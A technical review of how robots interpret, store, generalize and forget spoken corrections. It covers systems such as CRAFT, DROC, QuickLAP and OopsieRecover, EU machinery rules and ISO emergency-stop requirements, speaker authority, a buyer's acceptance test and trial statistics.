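Someone watching a robot clear a table says "don't put that cup in the bin", and the robot puts the cup down. The next day the robot has to clear another table, and it's unclear how much of the remark still applies. The person may have wanted to keep that one cup, or all paper cups like it. They may have objected to the robot clearing that table, or throwing away anything of theirs.

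Suppose that the robot now finds the same cup on the kitchen counter, a guest's paper cup and used napkin on the table, and one of the person's old magazines on the counter. Each reading of the remark predicts something different:

| What the person meant | The same cup | Guest's paper cup | Guest's napkin | Person's magazine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep this cup | Keep | Bin | Bin | Bin |
| Keep all cups of this kind | Keep | Keep | Bin | Bin |
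| Keep everything on this table | Bin | Keep | Keep | Bin |
| Keep everything I own | Keep | Bin | Bin | Keep |

The correction could also be interpreted in other ways. If the user made it only because the cup still had coffee in it, it no longer applied by the evening, and the robot can put all four objects in the bin.

When a policy is fine-tuned on a correction, how the network generalizes determines when the correction applies again. Other methods store the correction outside the policy, so their designers have to decide which later situations it should apply to.

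### Using later feedback to narrow the meaning

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a correction's reach as the range of later situations it covers. In the paper's example, a robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and the person says "Not there." The person could mean to keep drinks away from the laptop or away from the edge. Both rules forbid the original spot until somebody moves the laptop to the middle of the table, after which only the edge rule forbids it.

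Their system gives a weight to each of about 1,800 possible rules. After every verdict from the person, it multiplies a rule's weight by 0.95 if the rule predicted the verdict and by 0.05 if it didn't, then rescales all the weights. Both rules predicted "Not there", so the ratio between their weights stays the same. If the robot later uses the old spot with the laptop in the middle and the person accepts it, the laptop rule's weight increases by a factor of 19 (0.95/0.05) relative to the edge rule's.

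The right rule may not be on the list, so the system also has a memory of past verdicts and a simple statistical model. When the robot has already had a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical situation, it follows the memory. Otherwise it averages the three predictions, with weights

ω_c ∝ π_c · Π_i p_c(y_i | x_i, a_i)

Here π_c is the starting weight of predictor c, which is 0.6 for the rules and 0.2 for each of the others. The last term is the probability that the predictor assigned to verdict y_i on action a_i in situation x_i. A predictor therefore gets more weight if it assigned higher probabilities to the earlier verdicts.

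In simulation, a robot earned 1 point for an acceptable action and lost 1 for an unacceptable action or 0.5 for asking a question. This method scored higher than using a memory of corrections alone, in both new and repeated situations. It also asked fewer questions than language-model agents with persistent memory, but some of those agents took fewer wrong actions and succeeded more often after the requirements changed.

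The study used simulated yes/no feedback, so it doesn't show how well the method would interpret a sentence. A robot learning by trial and error in a real home would also sometimes throw away the wrong cup. Asking "Do you want to keep all paper cups?" would distinguish between two of the readings without that risk.

### Storing a correction as a written note

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents DROC, an early system that turns corrections into text notes. When a plan or skill is finished, GPT-4 reads the record of the exchange and extracts whatever might help in similar tasks. Notes about plans include "the robot can only grasp one thing at a time" and a user's preference for milk over coke. Notes about skills include the gripper's position and how far to pull a drawer. DROC stores each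 note under the name of the task.

To retrieve notes for a new task, GPT-4 picks out stored tasks with a related meaning. DROC then compares images of the objects, because the words "open the drawer" don't show whether the drawer has a knob or a horizontal handle, which need different grasps. User preferences and facts about the robot can be retrieved for any task. DROC adds the retrieved notes to the prompt of the model that plans the steps or writes the movement code.

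How widely a correction applies therefore depends heavily on how GPT-4 words it. GPT-4 could turn the same remark into "the user wants to keep the blue cup" or "the user wants to keep cups."

In one test, the robot learned while putting scissors away that the user wanted stationery in the white drawer, and then had to clean a table. Across the tests of user preferences, it needed an average of 0.5 corrections on the new task, compared with 1 for a version that reused saved plans without extracting notes. For common-sense lessons, such as putting the same types of clothing together, the averages were 0 and 1.5. Zha and colleagues ran only three trials per scenario and chose new tasks in which the notes were supposed to help. The results therefore show that the robot can apply a past correction to a new task where it is relevant, but not whether it would also apply one where it shouldn't.

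*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) describes a system that deliberately makes corrections more general. Its language model removes task-specific details from a remark, so an instruction with exact coordinates might become "move to the door handle". The system then stores the remark by action and object. Removing details makes sense for a movement, but in "don't put that cup in the bin", the word "that" may limit the correction to one cup.

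The system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* saves corrections as short rules or pieces of code and makes all of them available whenever it writes a new policy. It therefore can't fail to retrieve a relevant correction, but the language model must ignore the irrelevant ones.

### Storing a correction as a change in reward

A robot can also store a correction as numbers. The planner in *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores each possible path as R = θ · Φ. The features Φ measure things like speed and distance from an obstacle, and the weights θ set how much each feature matters.

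The person nudges the robot and speaks at the same time, for instance steering away from some traffic cones while saying "Stay away from the cones!" Two calls to a language model identify the relevant features, propose a change μ_i to each weight and estimate how clearly the sentence supports it. The new weight is

θ_i(new) = θ_i + [σ_i² / (Λ_i σ_i² + 1)] ΔΦ_i + [1 / (Λ_i σ_i² + 1)] μ_i

ΔΦ_i is the amount by which the nudge changed feature i. The variance σ_i² is small when the sentence is clear. Λ_i is large when the sentence doesn't concern feature i, which keeps its weight close to the old value.

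For example, if Λ_i = 1 and the sentence is clear (σ_i² = 0.1), the update adds 91% of μ_i and 9% of ΔΦ_i. If the sentence is vague (σ_i² = 10), the percentages swap, so the robot relies mostly on the nudge.

QuickLAP's planner uses the current weights for every path it considers, so there is no retrieval step. The features therefore determine where a correction applies. If a feature measures distance from cones in general, the correction applies to every cone. A robot with a single feature for paper cups couldn't represent a wish to keep only one of them. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2026 method that could help, in which a language model edits the features themselves after a correction.

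In a driving simulator, 15 non-experts taught a car with three methods. They ranked QuickLAP highest but didn't find it significantly easier to use. QuickLAP learned weights significantly closer to the intended ones than learning from steering alone did. In a simulated arm task, it reduced the error by 56%, from 0.102 to 0.044, which is less than the "over 70%" in the paper's abstract. Abi Nader and colleagues leave corrections by speech alone to future work.

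### Memory that lasts until the next day

In robot models, "long-term memory" often covers only the current task. The model in *MEM* (2026) keeps a written summary of what has happened so far and learns to drop details it no longer needs. The model in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) starts each deployment with an empty memory. These designs can help a robot follow a constraint while it makes a sandwich, but they don't carry a remark over to the next day.

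Systems that put a separate agent in charge of the robot can retain more. *CarryOn* (2026) extracts lasting preferences from conversation and stores them in a user profile, which its planner uses to choose the next subtask. If the user explicitly revises a preference, the system replaces or removes the old entry. In a sandwich-making test, 20 of 24 subtasks followed the revised preferences.

*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a system that keeps lasting preferences in text files and everyday exchanges in dated notes. An agent looks up the relevant text and combines it with current observations and safety constraints before sending the robot a request, so the stored text never controls the arm directly.

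*An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) goes further by revising its notes after each day, using the person's behaviour and feedback. However, *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) cites evidence that errors accumulate when a language model repeatedly rewrites its memory. In its own tests, access to the raw history of sightings helped a robot search for objects, but having the model write summaries as well did not improve the results.

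Those tests didn't involve corrections, but the same thing could easily happen to them. After a few rewrites, "don't put that cup in the bin" might become "the user keeps cups". Storing the original sentence with an image of the scene would let a later model reinterpret the correction.

### Inferring the reason for a takeover: OopsieRecover

*OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) starts from a physical correction. When a VLA is about to fail, a person takes over the arm, fixes the problem and describes the intended behaviour, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The person's exact path fits only that scene, so the system tries to infer a reason for the correction that would also apply in other scenes.

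A VLM picks out the objects and parts involved, and the software tracks them as sets of points in 3D. From the person's description and the movement of these points before and during the takeover, the VLM proposes an explanation in the form of a small program that calculates a cost:

C = C_gate · (C_correction + λ · C_task)

C_gate is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise. C_correction measures the mistake, such as the tilt of the mug, and C_task, weighted by λ, favours progress on the task. Because C_gate multiplies the other terms, a penalty for tilting can apply while the robot is placing the mug and have no effect when the robot later empties it.

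The software checks each proposal against the recorded takeovers, using the product of C_gate and C_correction as a score. The average score must be higher just before the takeover than during it or after the robot resumes. The score must also exceed a threshold at least once before the takeover. If a check fails, the VLM revises the gate, the correction term or both.

The threshold check is weak because the threshold is the lowest score from those same moments before the takeovers, when the gate was open. The check mostly detects a gate that never opened. A threshold this low also makes the correction more likely to apply too often than too rarely.

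In a new scene, the VLM finds the corresponding objects. If the score exceeds the threshold, the frozen VLA proposes several action chunks, a motion model predicts how each would move the points, and the robot executes the one with the lowest cost. Choosing among the chunks can't help if all of them are bad.

OopsieRecover used 5 to 8 corrections per task in simulation and 3 to 6 on a real arm. The team compared it with the unmodified π0.5 and a version fine-tuned on the same takeovers. Across three real tasks, OopsieRecover averaged 61.0% progress, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In simulation, fine-tuning helped only in the scenes where the person had given the corrections, while OopsieRecover's corrections carried over to new object positions and new scenes.

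One experiment tested more directly whether a correction applies beyond the scene where it was given. The system learned to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle from a single takeover, and the researchers then drove the arm towards the handle in ten new scenes. The correction activated and prevented a collision every time. But every scene contained the mistake, so the experiment couldn't show whether the correction would also activate when it wasn't needed.

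A person also had to sort the corrections into types, which partly determined in advance which later situations each correction would apply to. Since the cost functions describe spatial relations, they can't express a rule about who owns a cup.

### Corrections that spread too far

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) measured how often Mistral-7B, a small language model, applies feedback where it doesn't belong. They used 100 pieces of feedback meant only for certain contexts, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They tested the model on requests the feedback covered, similar requests it didn't cover, and unrelated requests.

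| Method | Effect where the feedback applies (higher is better) | Change where it doesn't (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The model was prompted to use the feedback only where it applied, but its other answers still changed considerably. Asking it to reason first about whether the feedback was relevant reduced this problem, but also made it follow the feedback less where it did apply.

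Stephan and colleagues' own method, C3PO, trains the model towards revised answers where the feedback applies and trains it to keep its original answers for the similar and unrelated requests. The similar requests teach the model where the feedback stops applying.

DROC also puts stored corrections in a prompt, so it could have the same problem. But Mistral-7B is old and small, and a current model may judge relevance much better.

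No robot study appears to have measured this effect with separate scores for scenes where a spoken correction should apply and scenes where it shouldn't. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because their score penalises unacceptable actions, but it combines the effects of applying a correction too broadly and too narrowly. They also tried a test in which some mistakes were more harmful than others, but it failed its validity check. The microwave test in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* showed the harm of an unnecessary correction within one task, not of a preference spreading to other tasks.

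A robot version of the RLVF test would be fairly simple to build. A person could tell the robot "don't put that cup in the bin", then present it with the same cup, a broken cup of the same kind and an empty crisp packet. That person would have to decide beforehand which of the three objects the correction covered.

### Conflicting and mistaken corrections

When a user changes their mind, the newer correction should normally replace the older one, as it does in *CarryOn*. A system that weighs all past verdicts adapts more slowly. Before each job, Zhang and colleagues redistribute 0.2% of the total weight among the rules in proportion to their starting weights, so that no rule's weight falls to zero. If all 1,800 rules started equal, a discarded rule would keep about a millionth of the total weight. If each verdict against the old rule shifted their relative weight by a factor of 19, the discarded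 rule would overtake it after about five such verdicts. Zhang and colleagues say that adapting reliably to changed requirements remains unsolved.

Two users may also want different things. CarryOn keeps separate profiles, and one test stores both users' profiles before one of them makes a request, to check that the robot doesn't mix them up. But separate profiles don't determine whose preference applies to a shared table. When OopsieRecover triggers several corrections at once, it adds their costs, so two opposing corrections could produce a compromise that suits neither user.

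Sometimes a single correction contradicts itself. One participant in the QuickLAP study said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle. Abi Nader and colleagues report that the update rule prevented the wrong change in the weights, but they haven't formally tested contradictory inputs.

A mistaken correction does more harm once the robot has stored it, because the robot can keep repeating the mistake. *Knowing When to Yield* describes a way to check factual claims. In one example, a simulated user tells a text-based agent that a saltshaker is in a cabinet. Accepting or rejecting the claim without checking has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for asking the user and 0.10 for looking. The agent opens the cabinet, finds only a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. A preference is harder to check, since looking at a cup doesn't show whether its owner wants it.

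The storage method also affects how long a mistake lasts. In Zhang and colleagues' system, one wrong verdict only lowers a rule's weight, but the robot would probably repeat the mistake in a nearly identical situation, where memory takes priority. OopsieRecover's ranking check is valid only if the person's takeover improved the situation, so a consistent human error could pass the check.

*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, recommends storing what the robot observed, what the person changed and what happened next, so that the robot can reassess the correction later. It also notes that some lessons stay valid longer than others. For example, a new connector can invalidate what a robot learned about how the part responds, while the order of assembly stays the same.

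### Inspecting and deleting stored corrections

Text is the easiest form to inspect. The files in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* are readable and editable, so a user could change "keep all cups" to "keep the blue cup". But deleting a preference may take more than one edit, because the same remark could also be in a dated note. The user would also need to find which entry caused an action. The readable log in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* could help, since engineers can match it to failures.

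QuickLAP's weights record how much the robot avoids cones but not which remark caused this. If the system logged every update, an engineer could subtract one, but the result would be approximate because later corrections responded to behaviour that the earlier one had helped to produce. OopsieRecover's cost functions are separate programs, so an engineer could delete one without affecting the others, although most users couldn't read them. If a correction was fine-tuned into a policy's weights, the straightforward way to remove it is to delete the recording and retrain.

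No published study appears to have tested whether ordinary users can find a stored correction, tell which situations it applies to and delete it, or whether the robot returns to its earlier behaviour after the deletion.

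## What open-ended instructions add to control of a deployed robot

A robot that accepts ordinary sentences gives the person in charge some control that buttons don't. They can redirect the robot without programming, tell it what not to do, and read the commands its high-level policy generates. The evidence is strongest for redirection. How much prohibitions and command logs help depends largely on whether the arm follows those commands.

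### Redirecting the robot without programming

People corrected YAY Robot and Hi Robot during a task without writing code, and neither robot needed retraining before it could respond. The same was true when people coached π0.7 through new tasks. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* points out that nobody could independently verify π0.7's results, because each team used its own test conditions and criteria for success.

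Companies that deploy robots still deal with recurring failures by training. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) lists some of its partners' problems, such as an inside-out garment and an ingredient that wouldn't stay in the scoop. The partners collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it on the robot and used the failures to decide what to record next. Almond, which builds a two-armed robot, spent four days on such cycles before its robot could smooth the rough edges of spacers.

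A spoken correction takes seconds, but it can't make the arm more precise. Speech is therefore better for telling the robot that the user wants something different, and training is better for fixing movements that the robot keeps getting wrong.

### Telling the robot what it must not do

A prohibition is harder to enforce than a single change of direction because it has to hold through every later command. Shi and colleagues don't report how often Hi Robot broke a constraint. Even a perfect high-level policy can only avoid writing the forbidden command. If it writes "pick up the cheese" when the gripper is already above the pickles, the low-level policy may still pick up the pickles.

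For anything dangerous, the robot needs a limit that its learned policies can't override. If a parent says "don't go near the cot", a VLM could mark the cot's position, and ordinary software could then reject any movement into the area around it, whatever the high-level policy commands. The VLM might mark the wrong place, so the robot should show the parent the area before relying on it. Sharma and colleagues' planner also turned "stay away" into a region of space, but it only penalized paths through that region, and a shorter path to the goal could outweigh the penalty.

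The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires something similar of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes operators make while the machine is learning. One way to satisfy both rules is to let speech tighten a limit but never loosen it beyond what the manufacturer has set. For example, a robot would always obey "slow down" but would obey "go faster" only up to a fixed maximum.

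### Reading the robot's commands

If a bowl ends up in the bin, the commands that Hi Robot's high-level policy sent to its low-level policy can show whether they included putting it there. A single policy that turns the user's words directly into movements leaves no such record. But the commands show only what the low-level policy received, which may differ from what the arm did.

Tests of instruction switching give a rough idea of how much a robot's logged commands can differ from its movements. In *DERAIL*, π0.5 failed about two-thirds of the switches at step 25, and in those cases a log would have shown a command that the arm never completed. The log should match much better when a command arrives at the start of a movement. No published study appears to have compared a robot's logged commands with its movements over an ordinary working day.

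A useful log would therefore also include the audio, the transcript, the camera images and the measured joint positions, all timestamped by the same clock. Suppose the user asked for the blue block and the gripper closed on the red one. If the logged command is "pick up the blue block", the low-level policy failed. If it is "pick up the red block", the transcript shows whether the speech recogniser misheard the user or the high-level policy misinterpreted a correct transcript.

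The European Union's rules on logs are narrower. In self-evolving machines, software that performs a safety function must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and that data must remain available for a year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. Both records are only for authorities to check compliance. A VLM that chooses sandwich ingredients doesn't obviously perform a safety function, so its commands may fall outside these rules.

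Under the Regulation, manufacturers should also, where relevant, make such machines communicate what they are going to do and why. Hi Robot's "I'll put it back" is one such message, but it helps the user only if the arm then puts the object back.

### Why a spoken "stop" is not an emergency stop

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out how an emergency stop should work on almost any machine. It defines the emergency stop device as "manually actuated", in practice usually a red button. A spoken "stop" meets few of the standard's requirements.

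| ISO 13850 requirement | Does a spoken "stop" meet it? |
|---|---|
| One human action triggers it | Yes, if the robot recognises the word the first time |
| The person operates a device by hand | No |
| It works at all times | No; noise or a broken microphone can block it, and some people can't speak or shout |
| It overrides every other function | Only if the speech recogniser and any model after it respond correctly |
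| It stays in force until a person resets it | Only if the designers add a reset; otherwise the next remark could start the arm again |
| Resetting it does not restart the machine | Only if the designers separate the two steps |

Liu and colleagues run both of VITA-E's models on a server, separate from the software that carries out the movements. They call the emergency stop "a reliable and highly responsive safety mechanism", and it worked in every trial. But a spoken stop depends on the microphone, the connection, the server and the model, and if any of them fails, the arm may keep moving.

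Teaching the low-level policy to stop is no safer. *DERAIL* trained a policy on the instruction "remain still", but the policy kept moving when it was switched from another instruction to that one mid-task. Engineers normally connect an emergency stop button to a separate safety circuit that acts on the motors without relying on any of these models.

A spoken "stop" is still useful for ordinary corrections. It resembles what the European Union's Machinery Regulation calls an operational stop, in which the motors stay powered and the control system monitors and maintains the stop. This suits a robot holding a bowl, because cutting the power could make some grippers drop it. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to make sure objects the machine is holding don't fall.

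An emergency stop can also create a hazard. A humanoid could fall on somebody if the stop immediately cut the power to its legs. The Regulation requires the device to stop the danger as quickly as possible without adding new risks, and allows it to trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid might need to sit or kneel before its motors switch off.

A robot arm also needs limits on its speed and force, because neither a stop button nor a spoken "stop" can be the main protection. A toddler beside the arm may not be able to use either one. ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, never a substitute for them.

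### Which rules apply, and from when

ISO 13850 covers machinery in general. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. If a standard for a particular kind of machine differs from ISO 13850, ISO gives precedence to the more specific standard. A builder therefore has to start with the standard for the type of robot and use ISO 13850 for the general design of the stop.

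The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding law and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires machines to have at least one emergency stop device that people can easily see and quickly reach, and that works in every operating mode. Hand-held and hand-guided machines are exempt, as are machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

Some robots fall outside the Regulation. It excludes machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, which could cover some prototypes. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under the EU's directives on low-voltage electrical equipment or radio equipment. The exclusions don't mention home robots by name, so a company selling one has to establish whether it counts as a household appliance.

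The Regulation has a special assessment procedure for safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The procedure could apply to a learned speech model if a manufacturer relied on it to protect people. But the wording leaves some doubt about a model whose weights never change after the sale, because its behaviour doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense.

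*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, changed how these rules fit with the EU's AI Act. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial online guide, most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

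The amendment didn't delay the Machinery Regulation itself, which still applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that harmonised standards on AI under the regulation don't exist yet, but the essential safety requirements apply in full. A company that launches a voice-controlled robot in the EU in February 2027 will therefore have clear rules for its stop button but much less guidance on its language model.

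### Whose words count

Most of the systems that accept spoken corrections cannot represent who is speaking. Hi Robot and VITA-E, for example, receive the user's words without the speaker's identity. If a child says "put the cake on the floor", the model receives the same text as if the child's parent had said it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that when a machine has several control positions, using one blocks the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. On a voice-controlled robot, this principle from older machines would mean that anyone can stop the robot but only one person at a time can tell it what to do. The Regulation also distinguishes operators from "exposed persons", meaning anyone in the area where the machine could hurt them. A visiting child may be an exposed person without being an operator, and so needs protection from the robot but not authority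 to direct it.

A household could apply the principle like this:

| Speaker | Stop the robot | Add a restriction | Give a new task | Lift a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the manufacturer's limits |
| Adult guest | Yes | Yes | If the owner has allowed it | Only their own |
| Child | Yes | Yes | From a short approved list | No |
| Unrecognised voice | Yes | Until the owner reviews it | No | No |

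This arrangement tolerates mistakes in recognising voices fairly well, because the requests it accepts from everyone make the robot do less. The main drawback is needless interruptions, since a child who discovers that "stop" works may say it repeatedly.

Obeying the most recent speaker would be simpler but could be dangerous. If a guest says "I'm allergic to peanuts" and the owner asks a minute later for peanuts in every bag, the robot should still keep them out of the guest's bag. When two adults disagree about something harmless, such as where the cups go, the robot can leave them where they are and ask.

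Whether to ask depends on what a mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the robot has misunderstood, L is the cost of the wrong movement and c is the cost of a question, then asking is worthwhile when

p · L > c

This assumes that the answer removes the robot's doubt. If pouring something into the wrong bowl is 50 times as bad as asking a question, the robot should ask whenever p is above 2%. If putting a bowl on the wrong shelf is only twice as bad, it should ask when p is above 50%. These numbers are hard to estimate, but the rule explains why the same doubt can justify a question before pouring and not before moving a bowl.

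The robot's questions don't help when the speaker lacks the authority to make the request, since a child can answer "yes, I'm sure". The robot should refuse such requests, along with any that would take it past its safety limits or that it can't carry out. There seem to be no published tests of whether the correction systems described here can refuse a request based on who is speaking.

The European Union's rules also require a machine to display the chosen action clearly, and to ask for confirmation where necessary, if one control device can trigger several actions. A microphone can trigger thousands, so the rule would apply to it if it counts as a control device. Unauthorised speech or text can also redirect robots that take open-ended instructions, so designers shouldn't assume that everyone who gives an instruction is entitled to do so.

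### What developers document about the robots on offer

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a waiting list for an API that lets other companies use its models over the internet. The company says customers upload recordings, train a model on its computers and then run that model on their own robots through a hosted connection. The announcement does not cover interrupting the models.

Customers who use Physical Intelligence's API may not get Hi Robot's ability to interpret remarks, even though both came from the same company. In its list of releases, Physical Intelligence presents Hi Robot as a research method from February 2025 and the API as access to its latest robotics models. A customer who wants voice correction needs to know which model interprets the remark, whether a new instruction discards the current action chunk, and what the arm does if the connection fails.

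That last question matters because most of the applications in the announcement used models on remote computers, and some had network problems. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* warns that a delay of even half a second could cause a serious safety incident. It cites Sunday Robotics, which moved its software from remote servers onto its humanoid after unstable home Wi-Fi affected the robot's performance. The European Union requires that a lost connection not create a hazard or prevent a machine from stopping after someone has given the stop command. An emergency stop that depended on the API would be very unlikely to meet this requirement.

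Customers also have to do much of the safety work themselves. 中村 (2026) notes in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* that they still need to connect and adjust the robot, test it on site and deal with failures.

The announcement's videos are demonstrations by the company and its partners. One, played at twice normal speed, shows a wheel loader filling a dump truck in Utah with nobody in the cab. Another, played at normal speed, shows Almond's robot smoothing spacers. The videos show that the models can do commercial work, but the captions don't mention anyone interrupting the machines. A person standing near the wheel loader would need a stop control that works despite the engine noise.

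Other developers are harder to assess from outside. Understanding Robots reports that Google has had a waiting list for its best robotics models for over a year, and that Figure has talked only about selling its hardware and software together. An outside laboratory would need Google's approval to test Google's models and one of Figure's robots to test Figure's models. These limits on access don't show how well either company's robots respond to an interruption. Most measurements of how robots handle interruptions come from research systems tested by their own developers.

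### An acceptance test

A buyer can learn a lot by interrupting the robot where it will work. The test below uses the kinds of remark most likely to expose the failures described so far. An emergency stop button has to be within reach throughout the test, and the objects should be soft.

| Test | What to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Early switch | Ask for a different object when the gripper has covered a quarter of the distance to the first | It picks up the new object without touching the old one |
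| Late switch | Ask when the gripper is 3 cm from the first object | The same |
| Stop near contact | Say "stop" when the gripper is 5 cm above a foam block | The arm stops before contact and doesn't move until someone releases it |
| Constraint | Forbid one object, make an unrelated request, and put the forbidden object within reach ten minutes later | The robot never picks it up |
| Noise | Repeat the other tests over recorded kitchen noise while two people talk to each other | The same results, with no response to the conversation |
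| Authority | Have a guest request a new task, then say "stop" | The robot follows the household's rule for the task and obeys the stop |

For the switches and stops, a loudspeaker should play a recorded remark when the gripper reaches the chosen position. This gives every trial the same timing, so the buyer can compare two robots fairly. Some trials should also use a person speaking live, because people react late and phrase things differently.

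Each trial needs four measurements: whether the robot succeeded, how long it took to respond, how far the gripper travelled in that time, and how many remarks it needed. Response time should be measured from the start of the remark, since the arm keeps moving while the person speaks. A robot that succeeds after one remark is much more useful than one that needs five, so the buyer should set a limit in advance, such as three, and count a trial that needs more as a failure.

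The distance travelled before the arm stops is roughly

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the gripper's speed, t is the delay before it begins to brake and a is its deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 100 cm/s², a gripper moving at 10 cm/s travels 5.5 cm, which is already too far for the stop test in the table. At 50 cm/s it travels 37.5 cm. Five times the speed gives almost seven times the distance, so the buyer should test stops at the highest speed the robot will use.

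Two more sets of trials help explain the failures. In the first, nobody interrupts, which shows whether the robot can do the tasks at all. In the second, a person types the correct command directly into the low-level policy when the spoken remark would have arrived. If the robot still fails to change commands mid-task, better speech recognition won't fix the problem.

### What 20 trials can show

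Many of the robot experiments described here used about 20 trials per condition. Suppose one robot succeeds in 3 of 20 late switches and another in 9 of 20. The second robot succeeds three times as often, but the difference could still be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test measures this. There were 12 successes in 40 trials. If the two robots were equally good, those successes would fall between them at random, and the test calculates how often the split would be at least as unlikely as 3 and 9. The probability of exactly 3 successes for the first robot is

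P(3) = C(20, 3) · C(20, 9) / C(40, 12) ≈ 0.034

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Adding the more extreme splits gives 0.041, and counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles it to about 0.08. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant. One more success for the second robot, 10 instead of 9, would bring the value down to 0.04.

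The uncertainty about each robot's success rate is also large. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 38% for 3 successes in 20 trials, and about 23% to 68% for 9 in 20. With 40 trials per robot and the same success rates (6 and 18 successes), Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.007.

Pairing the trials can strengthen the evidence without adding more trials. If both robots face the same 20 starting positions and remarks, the buyer can look only at the pairs in which one succeeded and the other failed. Suppose the scores are again 3 and 9, and the second robot succeeded wherever the first did and in six other pairs. If the robots were equally good, all six would favour the same robot with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. This is stronger evidence than the same scores from unpaired trials because both robots faced equally hard trials.

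Stops need many more trials, because even rare failures matter. If a stop fails with probability f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 successes in a row, or about two and a half hours at 30 seconds a trial. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995, or about 25 hours. The trials also need a variety of voices, distances and background noises, because repeating one recording would test the robot's response to only one speaker.
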